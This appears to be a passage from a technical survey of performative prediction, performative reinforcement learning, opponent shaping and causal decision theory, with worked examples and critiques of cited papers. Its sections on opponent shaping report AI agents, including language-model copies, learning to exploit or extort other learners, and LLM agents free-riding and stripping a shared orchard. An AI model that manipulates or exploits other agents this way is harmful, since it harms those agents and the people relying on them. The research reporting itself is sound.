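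Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ / c < 1

where the three quantities are as follows:

- ε is the sensitivity of the environment, meaning how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much a change in the data can alter the loss function's slope.
- c is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the model moves away from the best one.

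The seller's loss is its cost minus its revenue, which for the high-cost seller is q² − pq at a price of p. The slope of this loss is 2q − p. One more unit of supply lowers the price by 1, so ε is 1. A change of 1 in the price changes the slope by 1, so β is 1, and a change of 1 in the quantity changes the slope by 2, so c is 2. The ratio is therefore one half. The seller's forecasts match this exactly, since their distance from 8 halves each week, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. For the low-cost seller c is 1, the ratio is 1, and the forecasts stay 6 away from the stable price for ever. (The theorem as stated defines β more strictly, so that it also limits how fast the slope changes with the model. This would give the high-cost seller a ratio of 1 and leave it without a guarantee, but the proof needs only the part of β that concerns the data.)

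The condition is tight, because Perdomo and colleagues can construct cases where retraining fails as soon as the ratio reaches 1. But it can be too cautious for a particular problem. They simulated a lender scoring 18,357 loan applicants from a real dataset, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to improve their scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted only a little, and diverged when they adjusted a lot. Only the smallest level of adjustment in the simulation met the theorem's condition.

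A second theorem bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/c, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If the high-cost seller never brings more than 6 units, L is 6 and the bound is also 6. The true distance is 1, so the bound is loose in this case.

### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues present stability as a form of calibration, in which predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, but this kind of calibration guarantees less than it seems to.

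The calibrated model may not have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with biased coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a coin that leans towards heads lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model's forecast is 0.5 + θ. Coins that lean towards tails are the mirror image. The stable model has θ = 0.25. It correctly forecasts heads with probability 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coins more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds. Recommender systems that steer their users can gain in a similar way.

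There may also be several calibrated forecasts, some of which are much better for the people concerned. Suppose a lender charges a low interest rate when it forecasts a 10% risk of default, and 10% of borrowers default at that rate. When it forecasts 30%, it charges a high rate, and 30% default. Either forecast will be right. If the lender starts with the 30% forecast, its records will keep matching the forecast year after year, but they won't show what would happen at the low rate.

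A forecast can be useful even when it turns out wrong. Some American schools forecast each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those below a cutoff. Suppose a group of similar students have a 50% chance without help and an 80% chance with it, and the cutoff is 60%. If the school forecasts 50%, it helps the students and 80% graduate, but if it forecasts 80%, it gives no extra help and 50% graduate. No single forecast can be right. A forecast of 50% is far too low, but it is useful because it gets the students the help they need. The jump at the cutoff is realistic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin schools that show one.

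A school could avoid part of this problem by forecasting what would happen with and without help, then comparing the two forecasts to choose whom to help. But that requires data on similar students who did and didn't get help, and a school that follows its cutoff strictly has little such data.

### Policies that move rewards and transitions

In performative prediction, the learner deploys a model and collects data, but there are no states to move between. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to agents that act over many steps. The reward function and transition model depend on the agent's policy π, and the agent sees the state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy π is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that π brings about. It is optimal if no other policy would earn more when each policy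 acts in the environment it brings about.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so retraining leads the agent to always choose b. That policy is stable and has an expected reward of ½ per step. But taking a occasionally raises the reward for b, and the maximum expected reward is ½ + ε/8 per step, at θ = ¼. With ε = 0.2, that is 0.525 instead of 0.5. Further retraining never closes this small gap, because the agent is already at a stable policy.

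Retraining may also fail to settle, and Mandal and colleagues prevent this with regularisation, adding a penalty term to the objective. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure d, which records how much discounted time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. They subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward, where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squares of these amounts. The penalty is large for policies that concentrate on a few combinations, so when the environment changes slightly, the agent's best response shifts gradually instead of switching suddenly.

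Regularisation makes retraining converge, but where it converges depends on λ. Suppose the low-cost seller's objective includes a penalty of λq²/2. With λ = 1, the seller brings m/2 units at an expected price of m, just like the high-cost seller, and it settles at 4 units. That happens to be its optimal quantity, because the penalty exactly matches the effect on the price that the seller ignores. With λ = 3, it settles at 2.4 units, and its profit before the penalty is about 20 instead of 24.

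Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions to the policy. This can be an enormous number. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, λ has to exceed about 76,000. If there are four actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is then more than 90,000 under any policy, while the total reward is at most 10. An agent with this objective would pay almost no attention to its reward.

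Much smaller values of λ can be enough in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods on a grid where a principal agent steers a piece towards a goal and other agents, the followers, can overrule its moves at a cost. Each follower has a slightly different picture of the grid and responds to the principal's policy, so the principal's environment changes whenever its policy does. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the followers' responses were gradual but not when they were close to all-or-nothing. With gradual responses, it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the principal had to learn from sampled runs instead of being told the new environment, retraining ended near the stable policy, and more samples brought it closer. The experiments don't show that the resulting policy is a good one.

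The original theory also needs a separate entry for every state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments that a linear model can describe, which makes larger problems manageable. It still relies on regularisation, whose strength depends on how sensitive the environment is to the agent's policy.

### Stability by mixing policies

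Farina and Perdomo remove the restriction on sensitivity for predictive models by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms from online learning, where a learner picks a model in each round and then sees the data. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even when an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the learner's model.

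Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, then choosing uniformly at random among its T models is stable up to an error of at most the regret divided by T. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because a population that reacts to the model can't be worse for the learner than an opponent who can choose the data freely. It does need a bounded loss and a no-regret algorithm for that loss, which usually means the loss must be convex. By contrast, Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a single stable model can be intractable once εβ/c exceeds 1. In some problems, no such model exists.

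When the loss has enough curvature, retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch is a simple no-regret method. The low-cost seller can do this by expecting the average of all the prices it has seen. In the first week it expects 12 and gets 0, and in the second it expects 0 and gets 12. The average is now 6, so it brings 6 units, the price is 6, and the cycle ends.

For the students near the cutoff, the same method produces forecasts that hover around 60%. About a third of these students have forecasts just below the cutoff and get help, and 60% of the whole group graduate. The forecasts are right on average, so the school has no reason to retrain. But if the school could afford to help everyone, 80% would graduate. The stable forecasts therefore leave the students worse off than a constant forecast of 50%, which would put all of them below the cutoff.

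Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether mixing also works for policies. It works if only the rewards respond to the policy, however abruptly they change, but it can fail if the transitions respond. A simplified version of Mandal's main example has two gates in a row, each with a left and a right door. In one world the left doors are safe, and in the other the right doors are. A wrong door ends the run, and the agent gets a reward only if it passes both gates. The environment always becomes whichever world is worse for the agent's policy.

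The best the agent can do is choose each door with a coin toss, which gets it through both gates a quarter of the time. It can make the two worlds come up equally often by mixing runs in which the coin is tilted very slightly to the left with runs in which it is tilted to the right. The agent then gains nothing by changing its choice at one gate, since each door is safe half the time. Mandal calls this local stability and proves that an algorithm can always reach it, to any desired accuracy, with no assumption about the environment. But if the two worlds kept coming up equally often, a policy of always going left would pass both gates half the time, twice as often as the coin toss. The mixture is therefore not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in this kind of environment.

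A learner can do well at each gate separately and still do badly overall, because changing the policy at the first gate changes how often the agent reaches the second, by an amount that depends on which world it is in. When transitions are fixed, a policy visits any given state with the same frequency in every environment, so good performance in each state adds up to good performance overall.

It isn't clear that failing global stability is a problem for the coin-tosser, which is about as close to performatively optimal as possible. Global stability compares the agent's results with what another policy would earn if the environment did not respond to it. In fact, if the agent always went left, the environment would switch to the world where the right doors are safe, and the agent would never get through.

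Mandal also shows that approximate global stability is possible if transitions stay close to some reference model, even if they change abruptly within that range. If the total variation in transition probabilities is at most ε_P, the remaining error is at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while the total reward can't exceed 10. Mandal proves that learners with a limited number of trial runs can't avoid some error of this kind, but the proven minimum is only about 0.01 with the same numbers, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

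Both results on mixtures assume that the environment responds to the particular model or policy drawn each time. If people learn that a school or a bank is randomising and respond to the mixture as a whole, the guarantees no longer apply.

### Searching for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy directly. They observe that earlier methods in performative reinforcement learning all sought stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a constant amount, as in the example with actions a and b. Their algorithm tries pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions, lets the environment respond to each, and measures the reward each earns. It uses many such pairs to estimate which policy changes would increase the agent's reward once the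 environment has responded. It then moves the current policy part of the way towards the one that scores best under this estimate, and repeats the process.

Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the policy that is optimal for the regularised objective, which includes a bonus for acting unpredictably. The proof has four main conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, the agent must visit every state often enough, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the regularisation must be strong compared with the environment's response. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, so halving the error requires evaluating about sixteen times as many policies.

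Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with retraining in a simulated environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy gives it. Both methods started from a policy that chooses among the four actions uniformly at random. Every action has a reward of ¼ under that policy, so retraining never changed it, while their algorithm improved on it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, the random policy has a total discounted reward of 5, compared with 20 for a policy that always takes the same action.

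The result is encouraging, but the theorem can't explain it, because the regularisation in the experiment is weaker than the theorem requires. The four actions are interchangeable, so no small change to the random policy has a first-order effect on the objective. If the regularisation were strong enough, any policy with that property would be optimal, but the random policy isn't, even counting the bonus for unpredictability.

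Another approach calculates the effect of a policy change instead of measuring it. Policy gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward, usually with the environment held fixed. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to this calculation, one for how the policy changes the rewards and one for how it changes the transitions. In the paper's motivating example, a bank's lending policy affects how much capital people have, and therefore the average credit score of later applicants. A bank that sets its lending threshold based only on current applicants earns noticeably less than one that accounts for this shift.

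Basu and colleagues tested the method on the grid with a principal and one follower. After 1,000 rounds it reached a value of about 18, or 11 with regularisation, compared with about 5 for a more recent retraining method and about 0 for the one from Mandal and colleagues. However, the paper describes only penalties, of at most 0.55 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these can't total more than 5.5 in magnitude, so the reported values must include something else. The ranking may well hold, but the size of the advantage means little until we know what else the values include.

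Their theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the paper's claim of convergence to optimal policies. It allows an error of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the whole range of possible values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every policy has a value between −10 and 10, and the guarantee allows an error of at least 10.

Retraining needs only data from the environment the agent is already in, whereas both of these methods need information about how that environment would respond to other policies. Basu and colleagues' method uses a formula for the response, which a designer would first have to know or estimate. Chen and Huang's method finds the response by experiment, which took about 800,000 policy evaluations in their small simulation. A bank could not try out that many lending rules on real applicants. It would also need applicants to respond to a given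 rule the same way each time, even after learning from all the earlier ones.

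## Other agents that learn from what the agent does

Another agent that is learning may respond differently each time it faces the same policy. A poker player who has watched an opponent bluff for an hour plays differently against them than a newcomer does, and may play differently again tomorrow.

The simplest approach is to ignore the fact that other agents learn. An independent learner treats them as part of its environment and adjusts its policy to do better against their current behaviour. The convergence guarantees for such algorithms hold only in a stationary environment, whose transition and reward rules stay the same while the agent learns. If the other agents are learning too, those rules keep changing, partly because of what the agent itself does, and the guarantees no longer apply. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*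 that the learner is improving its policy on data about how its opponents used to behave, and argue that it should prepare for a predicted future instead.

Independent learning may then never settle, or it may settle on a bad outcome. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) observed both in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The independent learners kept failing to reach it, because whenever one favoured heads, the other adjusted to exploit that, and the first then had to change its play.

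In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Here, both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. But when the game repeats, a player can make cooperation worthwhile with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The independent learners rarely learned to do this and settled on defection, averaging −1.98 a round. Each had adapted to the other's current policy without accounting for how its own policy was teaching the other to defect.

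### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

One remedy is to include the other agent in the model. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) does this by extending the POMDP to an interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, another agent's actions can appear only as noise in the transition model T. In an interactive POMDP, agent A has a belief over pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the physical world and m is a model of agent B. The model m may be a simple rule, such as "B acts at random", or a full description of B's beliefs, preferences, actions and senses, combined with the assumption that B chooses rationally.

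Suppose A takes action a and observes o. A doesn't see B's action c or B's observation w, so it has to consider every possibility:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ₍ₛ,ₘ₎ b(s, m) Σ_c P(c | m) T(s′ | s, a, c) O_A(o | s′, a, c) Σ_w O_B(w | s′, a, c) [m′ = U(m, c, w)]

For each earlier pair (s, m), A works out what B would probably have done, which may require solving B's decision problem. It then predicts the new state from both actions and checks how well that state fits its own observation, much as in an ordinary POMDP. Finally, A considers what B may have observed and updates its model of B's belief accordingly. U(m, c, w) is the resulting model of B, and the square bracket equals 1 if this model is m′ and 0 otherwise.

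If B also has a model of A, then A's belief contains B's belief about A, which may contain A's belief about B, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a finite level. A level-0 agent uses an ordinary POMDP and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on.

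The example is a tiger problem with two players. Each gets the usual rewards for its own actions, but the tiger moves to a random side if either player opens a door. A player who listens hears the growl, which is still right 85% of the time. The player also hears a creak on the left, a creak on the right, or silence, which indicates with 90% accuracy whether the other player opened a door.

Suppose B is a level-0 agent that assumes it is alone, so it waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other before opening a door. A is a level-1 agent that knows this and that B starts with even odds. Both listen, and A hears a growl on the left and no creak. A now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 that B also heard a growl on the left.

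If the same thing happens again, A is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. A estimates a 70% chance that B has heard two growls on the left and is about to open the right-hand door, a 4% chance that B is about to open the left-hand door, and a 26% chance that B will keep listening. A can therefore predict that B, which had no reason to open a door at the first two steps, will probably open one at the third.

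Treating B as noise would lose this information. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's noise model has B open each door 10% of the time at every step. If A listens a third time and hears a creak on the right, the level-1 model makes A about 98% sure that B opened a door, so A should disregard the earlier growls. With the noise model, A would be only about 70% sure.

A's actions can also change what B believes, but only through what B observes. For example, if A opens a door, B may hear the creak and start listening from scratch. The interactive POMDP includes this effect, so it can account for B's learning, just as enlarging the state accounted for the tiger's memory, provided that A's set of models includes one that fits B.

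Modelling other agents this way takes a lot of computation. If A considers M models at each level, solving a level-l problem means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten problems at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and each of them is already hard. The number of possible beliefs also grows, because B can receive six combinations of growl and creak at each step, which allows 7,776 observation histories over five steps. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) identifies this exponential growth as the weakness of one leading approximation. Another, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) describe in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, tracks a random sample of possible beliefs at each level. This reduces the number of beliefs but not the number of policies to compare.

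In a finite hierarchy, every agent can also be surprised by an opponent that reasons at the agent's level or above. Adding a level doesn't solve this, because an opponent can reason at the new level or above it.

### Counting the other agent's next learning step

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), by Foerster and colleagues, presents a method that needs less computation. A LOLA agent estimates how its own policy will affect the other agent's next learning step, without reasoning about what the other agent believes, and chooses its policy partly for that effect. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two agents' interests largely agree.

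Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected returns. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, which is the change in its own parameters that raises its return fastest if θ₂ stays fixed. If the second agent learns in this way, its next step is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where η is the size of its steps. A LOLA agent tries to maximise its return after that step. For a small step, this is approximately

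V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The step Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, because the second agent is learning from what the first one does. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ therefore gives an extra term:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent gains or loses when the second agent's policy changes. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's policy alters the direction in which the second agent wants to move. Their product favours policies that teach the other agent to do what suits the first. (The full derivative has one more term, from the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁, which Foerster and colleagues leave out.)

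For example, two sellers with no costs bring q₁ and q₂ units to a market where the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Each extra unit from the second seller lowers the first seller's revenue by q₁, so ∇₂V₁ = −q₁. Each extra unit from the first seller lowers the second seller's gain from adding a unit, so ∇₁∇₂V₂ = −1. The extra term is ηq₁, which is positive, so a LOLA seller brings more than an independent learner would, so that its rival learns to bring less.

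The table shows where the sellers end up when η is one half, along with what Foerster and colleagues measured in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma, reward per round | Two sellers, profit per week |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 each | 16 each |
| LOLA against an independent learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the other | 18 for LOLA, 9 for the other |
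| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 each | 11.5 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents do better when at least one of them uses LOLA, even if the other is an independent learner. In a larger set of 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of independent learners. Tit-for-tat is a natural result of LOLA's extra term, because tit-for-tat rewards the other agent for cooperating.

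In the market, LOLA is again the better choice for each seller, whatever its rival does. But when both sellers adopt it, they flood the market and earn less than two independent learners would. Shaping makes an agent better at getting what it wants from another learner, but whether both benefit depends on the game.

### When the other agent is shaping back

The main theoretical objection to LOLA is that each seller expects its rival to give way, and neither does. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent, because it assumes that the other agent is an independent learner even when that agent also uses LOLA, and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". It adds that LOLA can push agents away from stable outcomes. In the two-seller example, LOLA learners move away from 4 units each, where independent learners would stay.

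One fix is to assume that the other agent uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tried this in the prisoner's dilemma, partly to see whether it would start an arms race. An agent that made this assumption got −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, which got −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other. This is some evidence against an arms race, but it covers only learners that follow gradients. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary searching more widely might find ways to exploit LOLA. In the sellers' market, assuming that the other agent uses LOLA leads to the same extra term and the same glut.

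LOLA also needs to know the other agent's learning rule, step size and policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to estimate the policy parameters from the other agent's behaviour. In their Coin Game, an agent gets a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses two points if the coin is its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that would result from ignoring colour.

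### Shaping through experience

Later methods don't need gradients through the other agent's learning. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (Lu et al., 2022), the shaping agent treats a long stretch of that learning as a single game. The other agent updates its policy several times over many rounds of play, and the shaper updates its own policy only after those rounds, based on its total reward. The other agent's parameters become part of the hidden state, and its learning rule becomes part of T. The shaper doesn't need to know that rule, because it can learn from experience how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns.

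Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models. They used two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters. One copy learned independently after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and learned only after a series of five games.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, and two independent learners ended up defecting against each other. When one player was a shaper, it scored 3.96 a round and the other copy scored 0.10. In matching pennies, independent learners roughly broke even, but the shaper won almost every round.

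This is worse for the victim than extortion in the usual sense. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can make its own gains over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other player's. The victim gets the smaller share, but still does best by cooperating. The shaper's victim, however, would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1 per round. It probably failed to learn this because it had almost stopped defecting, so its data contained few examples of the result. If so, its policy was close to self-confirming, like the seller's belief in a fixed price.

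The same method can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer for a player who doubts the other. Independent learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged a reward of 1.30 each. With a shaper, each player earned 3.96. The shaper was still maximizing only its own reward, which happened to require the other player's cooperation. To get mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's rewards to favor that outcome.

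### From mutual extortion to cooperation

In these experiments only one agent could shape. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) made shaping possible for both agents but designed neither to do it. They trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with the whole history of the game as input before each move. Each agent scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1.

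Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. It had to work out during the game which kind of opponent it was facing and adapt. Adapting without any change to the network's parameters is called in-context learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the parameters between games. Each agent therefore learned quickly within a game, which allowed others to shape its behaviour, and could also discover how to shape theirs through slower learning across games.

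The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents learned to defect. Further experiments suggest why. A network trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good response within each game. When Weis and colleagues froze this network and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

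Suppose an extorter insists on three times its opponent's gains. With these payoffs, an opponent that always cooperates gets about 0.43 a round and the extorter about 1.29, so giving in is better for the opponent than mutual defection. Two agents that both stuck to this demand would get nothing, since each can have three times as much as the other only if both have zero. But agents that adapt can each find that cooperating more is the best response to the other's demands. When Weis and colleagues paired two extorters and let them keep learning, both became more cooperative within games, and training then reinforced the change.

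This partly answers the objection that shaping methods assume a passive opponent, because here both agents shape and adapt. It also partly answers the worry about extortion, but only if the two sides are evenly matched. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' work, the victim could adapt but could not learn to shape, and the exploitation continued. The result is also fragile. With one of the two training methods, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection. The agents cooperated only if they had to infer whom they were facing, and a deployed agent may be told this.

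### Language models in larger groups

In games with more than two players, it is hard to reward or punish one agent without affecting the rest. Early tests with language models were not encouraging. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in a shared orchard and found them inclined to cooperate but not good at it.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight recent models in *OpenSocialJax*, which has two games for five agents. The agents can't communicate, and each scores only for the apples it eats. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean, and cleaning takes time away from eating. In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples are still hanging nearby. Each game draws its map and hidden rules from tens of millions of possibilities, then keeps them fixed for five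 trials of up to 400 steps. The agents write notes that carry over between trials.

The models learned the hidden rules quickly. In OpenCleanup, teams of GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model, cleaned their first patch of river after 58 steps in the first trial and after 11 on average in later ones. But in nearly every team, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. For four of the models, including GPT-6-Sol, teams also cleaned less in total and earned less. The agents that cleaned had in effect taught the others that they didn't need to. An agent running GPT-6-Luna, another of the four, wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

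In OpenHarvest, every team stripped the orchard before the end of every trial. By the last trial, agents running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash knew 76%, 78% and 76% of the apples' values, but they averaged 13.5, 10.2 and 8.9 points, so knowledge of the rules does not explain the differences in score. Claude's agents more often waited until an apple was at its most valuable, and they left more apples to grow back. They held back less from the third trial on, as they noticed that others took the apples they had left. With only three random set-ups per game, the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

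Guo and colleagues also put five different models in the same game. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it did among copies of itself, while the agents that cleaned least gained the most. The Claude agent was not necessarily being generous, since cleaning can also serve an agent's own interest. In a separate test with GPT-6-Luna, a lone cleaner among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did when nobody was trying to help the group, because there are no apples without cleaning.

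An agent has no such reason to persist in OpenHarvest, because selfish agents in the same test always earned more than cooperative ones in the same position. The Claude agent gave up its restraint, noting, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent that answers defection by defecting punishes only the defector, but an agent that answers a greedy neighbour by stripping the orchard also punishes the three others. OpenHarvest does let an agent punish one other agent at a time, using a beam that sends the target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. A Claude agent used the beam once or twice on the worst offender, without success.

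## Being predicted, and treating one's own action as evidence

An agent can affect others before it acts, if they can predict what it will do. Drivers cut in front of a self-driving car, for example, because they expect it to brake. By the time the agent chooses, it can't change the prediction, but its choice is still evidence about what was predicted. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether a rational agent should act on that evidence. A simpler version of the question is what an agent should infer from actions it has already taken.

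### Past actions as evidence

Someone who sees a doctor prescribe an antibiotic can infer that the patient probably has a bacterial infection, because the doctor has examined the patient. If the onlooker then picks a drug at random for the next patient, and it happens to be an antibiotic, the choice is no evidence of an infection. Statisticians call the first case conditioning on an action, which means updating every belief correlated with it, including beliefs about its causes. They call the second case intervening, which means setting the action from outside, so that only its effects change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(a) for an intervention that sets the action to a.

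Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, precisely defines conditioning and intervening on an action. A causal model has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable from its causes and a random term. To condition on action a, we keep all the equations and consider only the cases where the action is a. To intervene, we delete the equation for the action and substitute a for the action in the other equations.

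The difference matters for systems that act by prediction. A designer can train a model on records of experts at work, then have it predict what an expert would do next and do that. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a model can delude itself. In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert always knows which to open. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. But in its training data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there. If the model conditions on having opened box 1, the probability it assigns to the prize being there rises from one half to one before it has seen inside. If it had opened box 2, it would have become equally certain that the prize was in box 2.

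In a second example, the model imitates an expert who plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best arm, a the arm pulled and o the result. The two ways of updating are:

- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

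Suppose the model starts with a 20% belief that each arm is the best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best as it is if another arm is. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so a model that conditions on its own pull treats the pull as evidence that arm 3 is best. The table shows the resulting belief that arm 3 is best.

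| | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the pull | 33% | 82% |
| Intervening on the pull | 8% | 43% |

A model that conditions becomes more confident in whichever arm it pulls, even when it loses, so it is likely to pull the same arm again. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with 20 pulls per run. With conditioning, the model settled on a different arm in each run, and only one of these was the best arm. In one run it won 5 times in 20 and hardly ever tried another arm. With intervening, it chose the best arm for at least eight of the last ten pulls in every run. Six runs are very few, but the arithmetic above explains the pattern.

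The belief update in a POMDP has the second form, with no factor for how likely the agent was to choose its action, so an agent that uses it can't treat its own choice as evidence about the hidden state. It can still learn from its action's effects. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, an agent that opened box 1 would be right to expect the prize there, and the do-operator would give this answer. Using the do-operator therefore requires knowing what causes what, which records of behaviour may not reveal.

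Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to treat its past actions as interventions. The model chooses the actions, and at each step an expert who can see the hidden facts reveals what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's choice. This requires an expert during training, and how to do it from recorded demonstrations alone was still an open problem in 2021. The delusion matters less when the model can soon infer from its observations what the expert knew. Otherwise, a language model that has wrongly written that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers may treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

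### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem about an action the agent is still choosing comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all this.

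| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent conditions on its choice, the expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

If the agent intervenes instead, its choice doesn't change the probability p that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

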